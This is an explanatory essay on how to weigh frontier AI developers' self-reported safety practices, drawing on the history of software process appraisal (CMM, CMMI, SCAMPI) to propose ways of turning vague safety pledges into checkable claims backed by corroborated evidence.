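# How much weight AI developers' self-reported safety practices deserve without documentary evidence

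## What AI developers report about safety, and what software appraisal learned about such reports

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. These companies test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and misuse, and decide when a model is fit to release. They do nearly all of this in private, so outsiders learn about it mainly from what the companies choose to publish and have to decide how far to believe it.

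The US Department of Defense had much the same trouble with its software contractors in the 1980s. Its attempts to solve the problem grew into process appraisal, a discipline in which appraisers examine in a structured way how an organisation does its work and rate it against a reference model of good practice. Appraisers have dealt with firms' descriptions of their own practices for some forty years, and much of what they learned applies to AI.

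### What developers publish, and who relies on it

Definitions of "frontier" vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the state of the art. California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a "large" one as a frontier developer that also has annual revenue above $500 million. Outsiders score only a few companies; the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card, covers nine.

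A self-report is any statement by a developer about its own safety practice. The most prominent kind is the safety framework, a published document in which the developer names the severe risks it tests for, the thresholds it sets and what it will do when a model reaches them. OpenAI's framework, for instance, sets a "High" threshold for a model that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A framework mostly states what the developer intends to do. The developer reports what it did in a system card, which is published with a particular model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Outside testers often contribute to system cards, but the developer is still the author. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say over what goes into its system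 cards.

Developers also answer surveys. In April 2026 the institute sent nine companies 35 questions on matters they seldom publish, such as whistleblowing policies and internal use of models, and five replied. Some of the replies went directly into the material that the index's reviewers graded. For example, the entry recording that Anthropic had "substantially implemented" its framework is based on Anthropic's survey response. Interviews with executives and legal filings are also self-reports. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the state keeps these summaries out of public records.

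The most important pledges came from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen organisations, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to define thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep it below its threshold.

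The signatories also promised to be open about how they carried this out, except where openness would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. That exception is large, because the records that would prove a practice took place, such as test logs, minutes of release decisions and security reviews, are often ones a company can call sensitive. The signatories agreed only to explain how, "if at all", external parties help assess whether they keep to their frameworks.

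Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research group that evaluates AI models. Ten of those twelve were among the original sixteen. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that IBM had instead summarised its existing governance practices, and that Samsung had published a framework for AI on devices. Mistral and Zhipu had published none, and the Future of Life Institute still found none from either in mid-2026, by which time Zhipu was trading as Z.ai. Anyone can check whether a company has published the document it pledged, but it is much harder to find out whether staff follow it.

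Many people have to act on these documents anyway. Regulators are among them, since companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, and California requires large developers to publish theirs. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, add investors weighing their exposure to AI risks, businesses that build products on a developer's model and may inherit its liabilities, and campaigners. Brundage and colleagues add insurers. Few of these readers, and few of the people who make scorecards, can see more of what happens inside a company than the general public can. Stelling and colleagues, who scored twelve frameworks for the non-profit SaferAI, warn that documented commitments may not match actual practice. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it has to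 assume official company reports are truthful.

### From the 1987 questionnaire to the 1991 model

In the early 1980s the Department of Defense lost money and time on software because it misjudged which contractors could deliver, according to O'Connell's *Can you trust software capability evaluations?* (2000). The Air Force wanted a better way to choose contractors, and Carnegie Mellon University won the bid to set up a Software Engineering Institute (SEI). In 1986 the SEI hired Watts Humphrey, a former head of software development at IBM. Humphrey later told the journalist Koch, for *Bursting the CMM Hype* (2004), that all the Air Force's projects were in trouble, no matter who was doing the work. So he set out to examine how contractors worked, on the theory that a sound process makes a sound product more likely.

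The resulting questionnaire, in *A Method for Assessing the Software Engineering Capability of Contractors* (Humphrey, Sweet and colleagues, 1987), had 101 yes-or-no questions, 85 about organisation and process and 16 about tools. They covered, for example, whether the firm conducted code reviews, whether it had a formal procedure for estimating cost, and whether quality assurance staff could report to someone other than the project's own managers. The answers placed each project on one of five levels. To reach level 2, a project needed a yes to at least 27 of the 33 level-2 questions (a threshold of 80%) and at least 11 of the 12 that the SEI had starred as most important (a threshold of 90%). For level 3, the assessors applied the same percentages to the level-2 and level-3 questions combined, and so on for the higher levels. The organisation's level was the average across its projects.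 Humphrey and colleagues admitted in a footnote that they had picked the percentages arbitrarily, for the sake of consistency.

Bidders received the questions in advance, with the request for proposals. The SEI deliberately gave contractors time to prepare, hoping that they would improve by doing so. But a firm could also prepare by learning the right answers. Jesse Martak, who had run a development group in Westinghouse's defence business, told Koch, "It was easy to cram for the test."

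Koch's account is slightly unfair to the 1987 method, which was more than a form. Humphrey and colleagues had told buyers to send a trained team to each bidder, normally for at least three working days, and to ask for material supporting the yes answers that determined the firm's level. The check existed on paper, but people seem to have used it badly. Four years later, Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1991) complained in *Capability Maturity Model for Software* that users had too often mistaken the questionnaire for "the model" itself.

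To fix this, they wrote the model out in full as the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), which consists of goals and practices in areas such as project planning. Under the CMM, the questionnaire is only a starting point. Managers at the site fill it in, and a trained team tallies the answers to decide what to investigate. The team then visits the site, interviews staff, reads documents and rates each area as not, partially or fully satisfied. If the firm has missed an area's goals, the team can report a finding no matter how many questions the firm answered "yes".

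One question, for example, was whether a firm used a documented procedure to estimate the size of its software. Under the old scoring, a yes counted unless someone probed it. The new scoring would not accept a sheet naming the employee who does the estimates. The team would expect a procedure that draws on data from past projects and requires written assumptions and a review of the estimates. The SEI also began to train and authorise lead appraisers to head these teams. Martak recalled warning his management that nobody could fool a good lead appraiser.

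In *A critical look at software capability evaluations*, Bollinger and McGowan (1991) examined the statistical reliability of the Defense Department's grading system and concluded that the department should abandon it rather than repair it. They wrote a month before the CMM appeared, so they were criticizing the older scoring. The newer method could be gamed too. Sending in appraisers made this harder and more expensive, but by 2000 O'Connell was describing contractors who gave vague answers, offered unsuitable projects as samples and coached their staff before interviews.

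The five levels survived all of this largely intact. The summary below follows Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993), in *Capability Maturity Model, Version 1.1*.

| Level | Name | How the organisation works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | Staff improvise. Success depends on particular people, and plans collapse in a crisis. |
| 2 | Repeatable | Each project has basic controls on cost, schedule and requirements, so the firm can repeat earlier successes on similar work. |
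| 3 | Defined | The whole organisation shares a documented standard process, which each project adapts. |
| 4 | Managed | The firm measures its process and its products, and can predict results within known limits. |
| 5 | Optimizing | The firm analyses the causes of defects and keeps changing the process to prevent them. |

The SEI later replaced the CMM with a broader model, CMM Integration (CMMI). A parallel international project, SPICE, led to the standard ISO/IEC 15504 and then to the ISO/IEC 33000 series. All of them rate how an organisation works, and a good rating does not guarantee a good product. Koch cites a survey of 89 software applications by the inspection company Reasoning, which found on average no difference in defects between firms that claimed a CMM level and firms that did not. The level-5 firms had the highest defect rates. However, when Reasoning sent the code back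 for repair, only the firms that claimed a CMM level returned better code. An AI developer could likewise prove that it ran every test in its framework and still have chosen poor tests.

### What it means for a report to carry weight

A report carries weight to the extent that a company is more likely to make it when the practice exists than when it doesn't. Suppose every bidder for a contract says it reviews its code, whether or not it does, because the contract depends on the answer. The buyer learns nothing from a yes, even though many of the answers are true. Now suppose that a trained team will arrive next month and ask for the review records. Some of the firms without reviews will drop the claim and others will fail to support it, so a claim that holds up after the visit is evidence that the firm reviews its code.

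An honest statement can still deserve little weight. A manager who sincerely believes that the teams follow the written procedure will say so whether or not they do, so the statement is weak evidence of what the teams do. A document's weight also depends on which claim it is used to support. A published safety framework is conclusive evidence that the company has published a framework, but much weaker evidence that anybody ran the promised tests before the last release.

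### Where the comparison with AI holds, and where it is weaker

In the respects that matter most for judging a self-report, an AI developer today is in about the same position as a defence contractor in 1987. It knows things about its own practices that the reader does not, and it benefits from a good score. It can often anticipate the questions, since the Future of Life Institute publishes its survey and changes it little between editions. Its practices, like a contractor's code reviews, also ought to leave records that a visitor could ask to see.

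Most people who score AI developers have less leverage than the Air Force had, because they have no contract to withhold. Contractors let the Air Force's team in because they wanted the Air Force's money. When the institute sent questions to nine AI companies in 2026, four didn't reply.

AI practice also changes faster. Paulk and colleagues thought in 1991 that a firm might need ten years or more to build a culture of continuous improvement, and Koch reports that most experts considered a CMM rating stale after about two years. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. So a scorer has to treat a report's date and the model it refers to as part of the claim.

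There are also very few AI developers. The SEI could refine its model using the experience of a whole industry, and by 2004 about 220 people were authorised to lead CMM appraisals. Nine companies are too few to establish statistically how far developers' self-reports differ from the facts, so figures from software serve as a rough starting guess. With so few companies, however, outsiders could examine each one in depth.

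AI safety has no agreed reference model yet. Stelling and colleagues built 65 criteria from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, while the Future of Life Institute uses 37 indicators and lets its reviewers decide how to weigh them. The developers' frameworks also differ on basic points, with METR finding conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve. The lack of an agreed model probably matters less than it seems to, because an assessor can establish whether a company did what it said it would do before anyone settles what it should do. Humphrey and colleagues conceded in 1987 that software engineering had no standard, well-accepted measures, but they began appraising firms anyway.

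The most serious difference is the kind of harm involved. A contractor that overstated its abilities delivered late or over budget, and the buyer found out. AI safety frameworks exist to prevent events that are rare and very large. California's threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Stelling and colleagues point out that some of these harms could be irreversible, which would remove the feedback that let older industries learn from their accidents. A developer could skip its tests for years with no visible consequence, so a clean record is weak evidence that the testing took place, and the scorer has to look for evidence of the testing itself.

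## Turning a safety claim into something that can be checked

A company that says "we test our models with outside experts" may mean that it plans to bring experts in next year, that its rules call for them, or that a few experts tried out its latest model for an afternoon. Before looking for evidence, a scorer has to work out which of these the company is claiming, and for which models and dates. Often the published wording doesn't make this clear, so the scorer has to write a more specific version of the claim and check that.

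### Five claims that sound alike

| Claim | Example | What it takes to show it |
|---|---|---|
| We intend to do X | "Outside experts will test our next model." | A dated promise, and a second look once the date has passed |
| We have a policy on X | "Our release procedure calls for outside tests." | The procedure, with the date it came into force |
| We did X for this model | "Outside experts tested Model M before release." | Records from that one release |
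| We do X every time | "Outside experts test every model before release." | A full list of releases, with records for all of them or for a sample the company did not choose |
| X works | "Outside tests catch dangerous abilities." | Results that would have looked different if the tests were no good |

A claim in one row of this table does not guarantee the claim in the next, though it is easy to assume that it does. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a short system card), even though its framework committed the company to sharing evaluation results. A policy may also fail to reach the people who do the work. Koch interviewed Rick Harris, who ran application development at OnStar, a division of General Motors, and had hired a contractor rated at CMM level 5. One of its managers did not know how to plan software tests, and Harris's staff had to train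 him.

A safety test can also take place without being a good one. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the web page where it logs changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026), some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic thought it unlikely that this had hidden much, but the statement "we evaluated the model" would have been true whether or not the evaluations included those techniques. Similarly, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that an evaluator from METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring of the AI agents it uses internally and found several vulnerabilities nobody had known about.

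A company may also run careful tests that no public policy mentions, so the lack of a published policy is only weak evidence that the company doesn't do the testing.

### Scope, and the "enterprise level 5" companies

Even a well-documented claim may cover much less than it seems to. In 2004 Koch found four outsourcing companies, Cognizant, Patni, Satyam and Zensar, advertising "enterprise CMM 5" without saying where the appraisals took place or how many projects they covered. Every services company he interviewed claimed that its rating applied to the whole firm, although appraisers had looked at only 10 to 30 percent of its projects. An SEI official told him that no company made such claims.

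The companies argued that a firm at level 3 or above has one standard process, so if the sampled projects follow it at level 5, the others presumably do too. Koch replied that the process may have changed since the appraisal, that the firm may have bought other companies or moved into new kinds of work, and that some of these firms were hiring 50 to 60 developers a week, who all needed training.

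Suppose a firm has 100 projects, 12 of which ignore the standard process, and the appraisers choose 20 at random. The chance that they miss all 12 is about one in seventeen. So if all 20 sampled projects follow the process, that is decent evidence that most of the firm's projects do, but poor evidence that all of them do. The evidence is weaker still if the firm helps choose the sample. The SEI later made appraisers file a statement listing the projects and units they had examined, but it did not make the firms publish it. One Indian chief executive told Koch that fewer than 10 percent of customers asked for proof of a rating.

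An AI developer can similarly overstate the scope of its testing by testing only its best-known public model and then saying that it tests its models. To prevent this, a scorer needs to specify several things.

To check a safety claim, a reader most needs to know which models it covers, and whether those include models that only the company's own staff use. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) promises a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before a new frontier model's first external deployment, though a footnote exempts low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. That promise alone does not limit how long staff can use the model before it is released. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers agents that OpenAI uses only internally if they represent a substantial increase in capability. It says that "every covered model" goes through a set of automated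 tests, but in unclear cases OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group decides which models count as covered. If several teams at a company release models, the company should also state which teams the claim binds.

A safety claim is also easier to check when it gives dates for both the practice and the policy text. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into force between February and July 2026, so "Anthropic's policy requires it" is hard to check without a version number.

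Thresholds are harder to define precisely. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) cites a useful test from the UK government, which asked for thresholds specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met them. Few thresholds meet this standard. Anthropic (2026), explaining its rewritten policy, admitted that its own thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either.

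The last question is who decides. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership can approve or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. The statement "Our safety group reviewed the release" could therefore be true even if the group advised against the release. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues note that an earlier version of its framework named three councils. With those names, a scorer could at least have asked whether a particular council had met.

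### Wording that nothing could contradict

All three companies hedge on outside testing, as Charnock and colleagues show by comparing their wording. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate". Google DeepMind draws on external evaluations "as appropriate", and uses the same phrase for its overall risk management process. OpenAI will work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible", but only if it has already decided that a release warrants deeper testing. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) was still calling it the foundation of its approach in May 2026.

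OpenAI would keep its word if it brought in three outside groups to test its next model, but also if it brought in none because it judged that the release did not warrant them or because nobody suitable was free. Its statement should therefore get almost no credit as evidence that outsiders will test the model.

Some promises are weaker than they look because the company decides when they apply. Anthropic says it will get an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. But Anthropic decides whether the model is highly capable, and its own officers, board or trustees judge whether the redactions are significant.

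These same documents contain many statements that could turn out false. Anthropic promises to produce a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees. Google DeepMind says it will review its framework at least once a year. OpenAI says that if a model reaches the "Critical" level, it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A scorer should list these statements separately, because they are the only ones a later check can settle.

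A hedged safety commitment may still imply a record that outsiders can ask for. OpenAI has committed to documenting the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. If the group decided that a release did not need outside testers, there should be a record of that decision, and whether it exists is a factual question.

### SaferAI's reading of twelve frameworks

SaferAI's study of this wording is the most thorough. Stelling and colleagues applied their 65 weighted criteria to twelve frameworks and published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores. A criterion that the framework doesn't mention gets 0%, a barely acknowledged one gets 10%, and the scale then rises through 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% to 100%. "We may consider" earns less than "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

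The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions. The last column below shows the score a company would get if it copied the best wording any of the twelve had used for each criterion.

| Dimension | What it covers | Lowest to highest | Median | Best of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks, and modelling how they lead to harm | 7–32% | 16% | 47% |
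| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting a tolerable level of risk, and measurable thresholds | 5–28% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards and monitoring | 5–41% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who challenges and audits, and what the company discloses | 7–49% | 20% | 75% |

Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI had helped write, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%, and a company with the best wording on every point would have scored 54%. Anthropic's scores are for a May 2025 version of its policy, which it has since replaced.

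Stelling and colleagues' most important finding for a scorer is that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do, judge whether its planned response is adequate, or tell whether it has kept a commitment. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk they would accept, and all scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators report without interference. They did better on procedures for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, where ten scored 50% or more.

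Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so they may have overrated a company that promises a lot and does little, and underrated one that does more than it writes down. They also suggest that companies further from the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the leading five scored highest. In terms of the five claims, Anthropic's score of 34% measures its intentions and policies, although the scale defines 75% as meaning that "implementation appears thorough", which a policy document cannot show.

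### Whether flexible wording has a good excuse

Developers have reasons for writing this way. Google DeepMind says that its assessments involve some subjective judgement because the science of AI risk assessment is still developing, and that it cannot always foresee which safeguards future models will need. Anthropic dropped some of its fixed testing methods in 2024 because these can go out of date as research advances.

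The immaturity of the science is a good reason to leave the method open, but a much weaker reason to leave open whether anybody outside tests the model, who decides, and whether the company explains itself. A company can leave the method open and still make specific commitments. Anthropic's current policy, for example, doesn't specify what a convincing safety argument must contain, but it does specify how often the company will publish a risk report. The shortage of qualified testers constrains OpenAI, but neither that nor the immature science prevents it from promising to name the outside testers in every system card, or to say that there were none and why.

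A better argument against precise promises is that they can backfire. Anthropic originally had to run its evaluations every three months, and in its 2024 review it admitted finishing one round three days late. It said the interval had pushed teams to rush testing, and extended it to six months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe a more serious problem with the old policy: because crossing a threshold would trigger costly safeguards or even a pause, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed it.

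Both drawbacks are real, but vaguer wording leaves the incentive to play down a risk in place and mainly makes it harder for outsiders to notice when a company does so. A firm rule with written exceptions would work better, because the company could depart from it for good reason and outsiders could count how often it did. Stelling and colleagues also accept that a third-party audit of actual practice can make up for soft public wording. Scorers bear some responsibility for how precise policies are. Anthropic's three-day slip came to light because its policy contained a date and the company checked itself against it. If scorers punish that slip more than a promise with no date, developers will learn to leave dates out.

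### When the text changes before anyone checks

The industry's best-known safety promise was Anthropic's commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Later versions of the policy described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026.

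Anthropic argued that if one developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It also said that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, that governments were moving slowly, and that it might be impossible for one company to achieve the strongest safeguards alone. It now lists those safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It still promises to delay development in some circumstances, for instance if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes its lead is significant. It kept the safeguards already in place and added the regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, which it explicitly says are not hard commitments.

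According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. A scorer should work from a policy's own text, because OpenAI's is narrower than Fortune's description. It allows the company to lower its safeguards in response to a rival only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, the company announces the change publicly, and its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's.

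Scorers should judge an action by the policy text in force that day and record any change to the text as a separate finding. Otherwise they will find breaches that never happened. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share unredacted risk reports with all its regular-clearance staff; since then, it has had to share them with at least 200 employees. If it shared a report with only 250 employees in August, it would comply with the July policy, but a scorer using the June text would record a breach.

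If a company drops a promise after the condition for it has arisen and without having acted, it has broken the promise, regardless of the new text. If it drops the promise earlier, the promise was neither kept nor broken, and the scorer should record it as withdrawn. Timing also affects how suspicious the scorer should be. Stelling and colleagues note that a draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack evaluations, and that the final version, in August 2025, omitted such thresholds. They found no clear justification for the weakening they documented at xAI, but credited Anthropic with extensive public reasoning.

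According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its promise. Williams and Freund, of the AI policy institute GovAI, are more forgiving. They think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment the company would not follow in practice, and they point out that a footnote in the previous policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. By the rule above, Anthropic withdrew the promise rather than broke it, because it had never announced that it had reached the point where it would have to pause. But only Anthropic could make that announcement. Two weeks before rewriting the policy, it had said it was getting harder to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The new policy replaced that threshold with a more demanding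 one.

After this episode, scorers should give less weight to any developer's stated intentions, even if that developer has not revised anything yet. A promise that a company can rewrite whenever it likes is evidence of what the company currently plans to do. That evidence is still useful, especially for the next few months, but a scorer should not treat the promise as a constraint on the company.

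### A vague pledge rewritten

A typical safety pledge might read, "We engage external experts to test our frontier models for dangerous capabilities, as appropriate." The company could replace it with the four statements below, one for each kind of claim except intentions. The pledge and the names, dates and numbers in the statements are invented.

| Claim | Checkable statement | What would make it false |
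|---|---|---|
| Policy | Since 1 January 2026 our release procedure has required an outside organisation to test each new model for help with biological weapons before anyone outside the company, or more than 100 people inside it, can use the model. Only the head of safety can grant an exemption, in writing. | The procedure has a later date, leaves out internal use, or lets someone else grant exemptions. |
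| This model | Organisation Y tested the release version of Model M from 2 to 13 March 2026, and the head of safety had Y's report before approving the release on 20 March. | Y tested an earlier version, or its report arrived after the approval. |
| Every time | From January to June 2026 we put five models into use that fell under the procedure, and here are their names. Outside organisations tested four of them beforehand. The head of safety exempted the fifth. | There was a sixth model, one of the four went out untested, or no written exemption exists. |
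| It works | Y reported that Model M could not carry out a listed set of tasks. In the six months after release nobody got it to do so, including the researchers we paid to try. | Someone documents a single success. |

The intention is excluded because nobody can check a plan until its date arrives, and by then it has become a claim about what the company did. The statement about all five models discloses an exemption, but it is still more useful than "we test every model" because it gives a number that a former employee or an auditor could contradict. The last statement is the hardest to rely on. OpenAI itself treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and six months without anyone succeeding mean little if nobody was trying, so the statement mentions the paid researchers.

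A scorer can draft statements like these from a developer's public documents, leave blanks where details are missing, and send them to the company to complete. If the company fills in the blanks, the scorer can ask for the records that support each statement, which a later section covers. Outsiders cannot check any part of the pledge that the company leaves blank, so that part should earn no credit.

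## Rules of evidence in software process appraisal

When a company fills in the blanks in a checkable statement, the scorer still has only the company's word, and someone has to decide which records and witnesses would prove it. Software appraisers have had a detailed rulebook for this since the Software Engineering Institute published the *Standard CMMI Appraisal Method for Process Improvement (SCAMPI), Version 1.1* in 2001. SCAMPI is the official method for rating an organisation against CMMI, the model that replaced the CMM. CMMI divides an organisation's work into process areas, such as project planning. Each area has goals, and each goal has practices that normally achieve it. Appraisers first establish whether one project carried out one practice, and only then ask what the organisation does in general.

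### The footprints of a practice

The organisation has to produce the evidence. Under an earlier method, the team searched documents and interviews for proof of each activity. CMMI covers systems engineering and product development as well as software, and its developers thought that searching for evidence across such a large model would take too long, according to InformIT's *New Aspects of the CMMI SCAMPI Method*, a textbook chapter. They therefore required the organisation to link each practice to its evidence, and the team checks those links. The team reviews the material before its visit and can delay or cancel the appraisal if too much is missing.

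The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) assumed that any real activity leaves "footprints", which it sorted into three types. The examples below, from its *Lead Appraiser v1.2 Training* (2006), concern the planning practice of drawing up a work breakdown structure, a list of the tasks that make up a project.

| Type | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct artifact | The output that the practice exists to produce | The work breakdown structure, with task descriptions |
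| Indirect artifact | A by-product that shows the practice took place | Meeting minutes, the team's charter, development notes |
| Affirmation | A spoken or written statement that supports the claim, usually from people who do the work or use its results | "We used the WBS to generate the estimates." |

A direct artifact shows that the document exists, but a consultant may have written it the week before the visit. Minutes and notes help show where it came from and who worked on it, and interviews show whether anybody uses it. The SEI wanted a balance of these types of evidence. A team that relied too much on documents might be doing only a "paper review", and critics could say that an appraisal based on statements was neither objective nor repeatable.

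### Corroboration, and how later versions changed it

Under the 2001 rules, the team had to see a direct artifact for every practice in every sampled project, supported by an indirect artifact or an affirmation. Its face-to-face interviews also had to cover either every practice in at least one project or at least half the practices under each goal in every project.

The Software Engineering Institute's *Appraisal Requirements for CMMI, Version 1.2* (2006), which sets requirements for all CMMI appraisal methods, requires corroborated evidence to come from at least two different sources, at least one of which must reflect "work actually being done". A written policy and a manager's recital of it are two sources, but neither shows anyone at work, so they don't meet the requirement. An AI developer that offers only its safety framework and an interview with an executive doesn't meet it either.

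This wording requires two different sources but doesn't require them to be independent, so the author of a test report can corroborate it by vouching for it in an interview. Someone scoring an AI developer should ask for a second source that the author of the first doesn't control.

Later versions relaxed some of the 2001 rules and tightened others. *SCAMPI Version 1.2 Updates* (Ferguson, 2006) lists that year's changes. Appraisers no longer had to use questionnaires, with which software process appraisal had begun in 1987. The lead appraiser had to affirm in writing that the sample represented the organisation, and the executive who commissioned the appraisal had to sign the disclosure statement and authorise the SEI to audit it. Ratings now expired after at most three years.

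In 2011, version 1.3 dropped the labels "direct" and "indirect" and referred only to artifacts and affirmations. In *I hear that the new version of CMMI says we can ignore "Indirect" Artifacts*, lead appraiser Jeff Dalton (2011) explains that some users had found the distinction confusing and the cataloguing burdensome. He tells a reader who hoped to skip indirect evidence that a good appraiser still wants both the finished plan and the emails and calendar entries that show how people produced it.

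Version 1.3 also changed how much evidence each project had to supply. *How Many Sampling Factors Does It Take…?* (Campo, 2012), a tutorial by an engineer at the defence contractor Raytheon, describes the old and new rules. Version 1.2 had required an organisation with more than three projects to show at least three instances of each project-level practice. Many organisations supplied exactly three projects, however varied their work was. Under version 1.3, an organisation first sorts its projects into subgroups that work differently, for instance because they have different customers. At least one project in each subgroup must supply both artifacts and affirmations for every process area that the subgroup's projects carry out. At least half the sampled projects must supply both kinds of evidence for at least one area, and the rest need only supply one kind for one area.

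The minimum sample from each subgroup is the number of subgroups times that subgroup's share of all projects, with at least one project from each. Campo's hypothetical company has 149 projects in five subgroups, which gives a minimum sample of eight projects. The largest subgroup, with 75 projects, supplies three of the eight (5 × 75 ÷ 149 = 2.5, rounded up).

Eight projects out of 149 can give a fair picture if they are chosen at random, but a company that makes the choice itself can look much better than it is. Campo advises avoiding projects that are busy with customer reviews, which is reasonable but leaves the company room to pick favourites. The CMMI Institute, which now runs the appraisal scheme, has since removed much of that freedom. Under its *CMMI Appraisal Random Sample Generation Policy*, the institute's own computer system generates the sample for the main types of appraisal.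 An AI developer may release only a few major models in a year, so an assessor could often examine them all.

### Late documents, promises and coached witnesses

A company under appraisal has an obvious incentive to write any missing documents. Campo sets out the rule in version 1.3 that an artifact staff create after the team has begun its examination can never be the only artifact for a practice. Routine documents created during the examination, such as the minutes of a weekly meeting, can still support older evidence.

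*Appraising the Supporting Implementation Capability Area*, the CMMI Institute's guidance for current appraisals, also gives no credit for a statement that a project will carry out a process in future. Artifacts and affirmations must agree about steps that staff completed before the appraisal, and the evidence must come from the sampled projects and from people with a defined role in the work. If a scorer applied this rule to AI developers, much of what safety frameworks contain would not count as evidence of practice.

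The rules for interviews are harder to enforce. In version 1.3, an affirmation has to come from someone who carries out the practice, in an exchange that the appraisers control. The appraiser David Constant told Koch about a company whose managers had coached all the developers on what to say. He stopped the interviews and began naming the people he wanted just before each session. He also thought the company would easily have earned its level without the coaching. Signs of rehearsal are therefore a reason to look for other witnesses, but they don't by themselves show that the practice is missing.

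### From one project to a goal

Once it has the evidence, the team rates each practice in each project. These are the SEI's 2001 definitions, slightly condensed.

| Rating | What the team has found |
|---|---|
| Fully implemented | A suitable direct artifact, at least one indirect artifact or affirmation that confirms it, and no substantial weakness |
| Largely implemented | The same evidence, but with one or more weaknesses |
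| Partially implemented | No adequate direct artifact, but other artifacts or affirmations suggest that staff do some of the practice |
| Not implemented | Anything else |

Testimony alone can therefore never support a rating above "partially". On a literal reading of the table, an unconfirmed document rates even lower, because a good direct artifact with nothing to back it up falls under "anything else". A sensible team would ask for more evidence before recording that result, which the method allows.

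The team then combines the projects' ratings into one rating for the organisation, leaving out any project that hasn't yet reached the stage at which the practice applies.

| Ratings across the sampled projects | Rating for the organisation |
|---|---|
| All the same | That rating |
| A mixture of fully and largely | Largely |
| At least one partially, none "not implemented" | Largely or partially, as the team judges |
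| At least one "not implemented" | Largely, partially or not, as the team judges |

Before these ratings become final, the team shows its preliminary findings to people who supplied the evidence, including at least one from each project. They can correct mistakes and offer further evidence, but they can't negotiate the wording. The findings name no individuals or projects, which gives some protection to staff who spoke frankly.

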